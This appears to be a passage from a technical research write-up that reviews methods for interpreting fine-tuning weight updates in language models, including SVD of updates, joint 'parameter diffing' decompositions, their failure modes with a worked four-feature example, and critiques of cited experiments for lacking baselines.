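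In *SVD and VPD*, a post on a pseudonymous blog, bigsnarfdude (2026) applied singular value decomposition to the supervised fine-tuning update of a 13-billion-parameter model. In one matrix in layer 5, the leading write direction had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with a direction that an earlier probe had linked to an "authority register". In the other layers listed, the absolute similarity was at most 0.12. A similarity of 0.94 would be very unlikely by chance in 5,120 dimensions, but the post doesn't test whether removing this part of the update changes the model's behaviour.

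Other methods read an update without splitting it into components. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* proposes measuring the cosine similarity between an update and directions in weight space that represent known traits. This can flag only traits that already have a direction. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it differs from the original. The description is easier to read than a list of components, but it doesn't identify any part of the network.

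### Decomposing both models

We could also decompose the original and fine-tuned models separately and compare the results. For the four-feature matrix, the component for u₂ would be 2u₂u₂ᵀ before fine-tuning and (2u₂ + 0.4u₃)u₂ᵀ afterwards. The second matrix still has rank one, and an input of u₂ needs only that component. We would therefore report that the write direction of an existing component had turned by about 11 degrees, whereas decomposing the update would show a new component. Both descriptions are accurate, so the number of "new mechanisms" depends partly on the method.

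As with feature dictionaries, separate decompositions may differ even when the model hasn't changed. A joint decomposition would avoid this by using the same components for the original and fine-tuned models, while letting each component's strength differ between them. A component with zero strength in the original model would then be new.

This could fail in much the same way as a crosscoder. In the four-feature example, the natural description has a shared component, 2u₂u₂ᵀ, and a new one, 0.4u₃u₂ᵀ. On an input of u₂, one component is active in the original model and two are active in the fine-tuned model, for a total of three. An alternative description uses 2u₂u₂ᵀ only in the original model and (2u₂ + 0.4u₃)u₂ᵀ only in the fine-tuned one, for a total of two. A penalty on active components would favour the alternative, and we would wrongly conclude that the old connection had disappeared.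 Giving each component a separate write direction in each model, as a crosscoder does, would remove this incentive.

Cao and colleagues propose joint decomposition under the name "Parameter Diffing" and leave it to future work. ASPD would also need some adaptation, because its components only have to reproduce a matrix's outputs on the training text and don't have to add up to the weights. It could miss any part of an update that didn't change the matrix's outputs on that text.

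The closest thing to an attempt is Dria's *components browser*, an online demonstration for one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Users can switch between the base model and a version fine-tuned on one person's coding style, and see which rank-one components are alive in each. Dria calls the difference a "fingerprint" of the fine-tuning. To support that claim, we would need to know how much the set of live components varies without any change to the model.

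In the same blog post, bigsnarfdude applied VPD to ten matrices of the fine-tuned model, but not to the original model or to the update, and stopped after 11,800 of a planned 50,000 steps. In some later layers, the number of active components per token fell from about 60 to between 2 and 7, which bigsnarfdude attributes to sparse changes from fine-tuning. But the original model might have given the same numbers, which is why the comparison is necessary. The run also allowed only 128 components per matrix, far too few to reproduce matrices whose rank can be as high as 5,120.

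Fully decomposing both the original and fine-tuned models would take a lot of compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe a method that needs less in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. The method looks only for components that process chosen inputs, and leaves everything else in a single high-rank component. They tested it on toy models and small language models, and used it to extract a part of one model that handles only CSS, the language for styling web pages. To study a fine-tuning update, we could choose inputs on which the two models behave differently, but we would miss any change that affects only inputs we didn't include.
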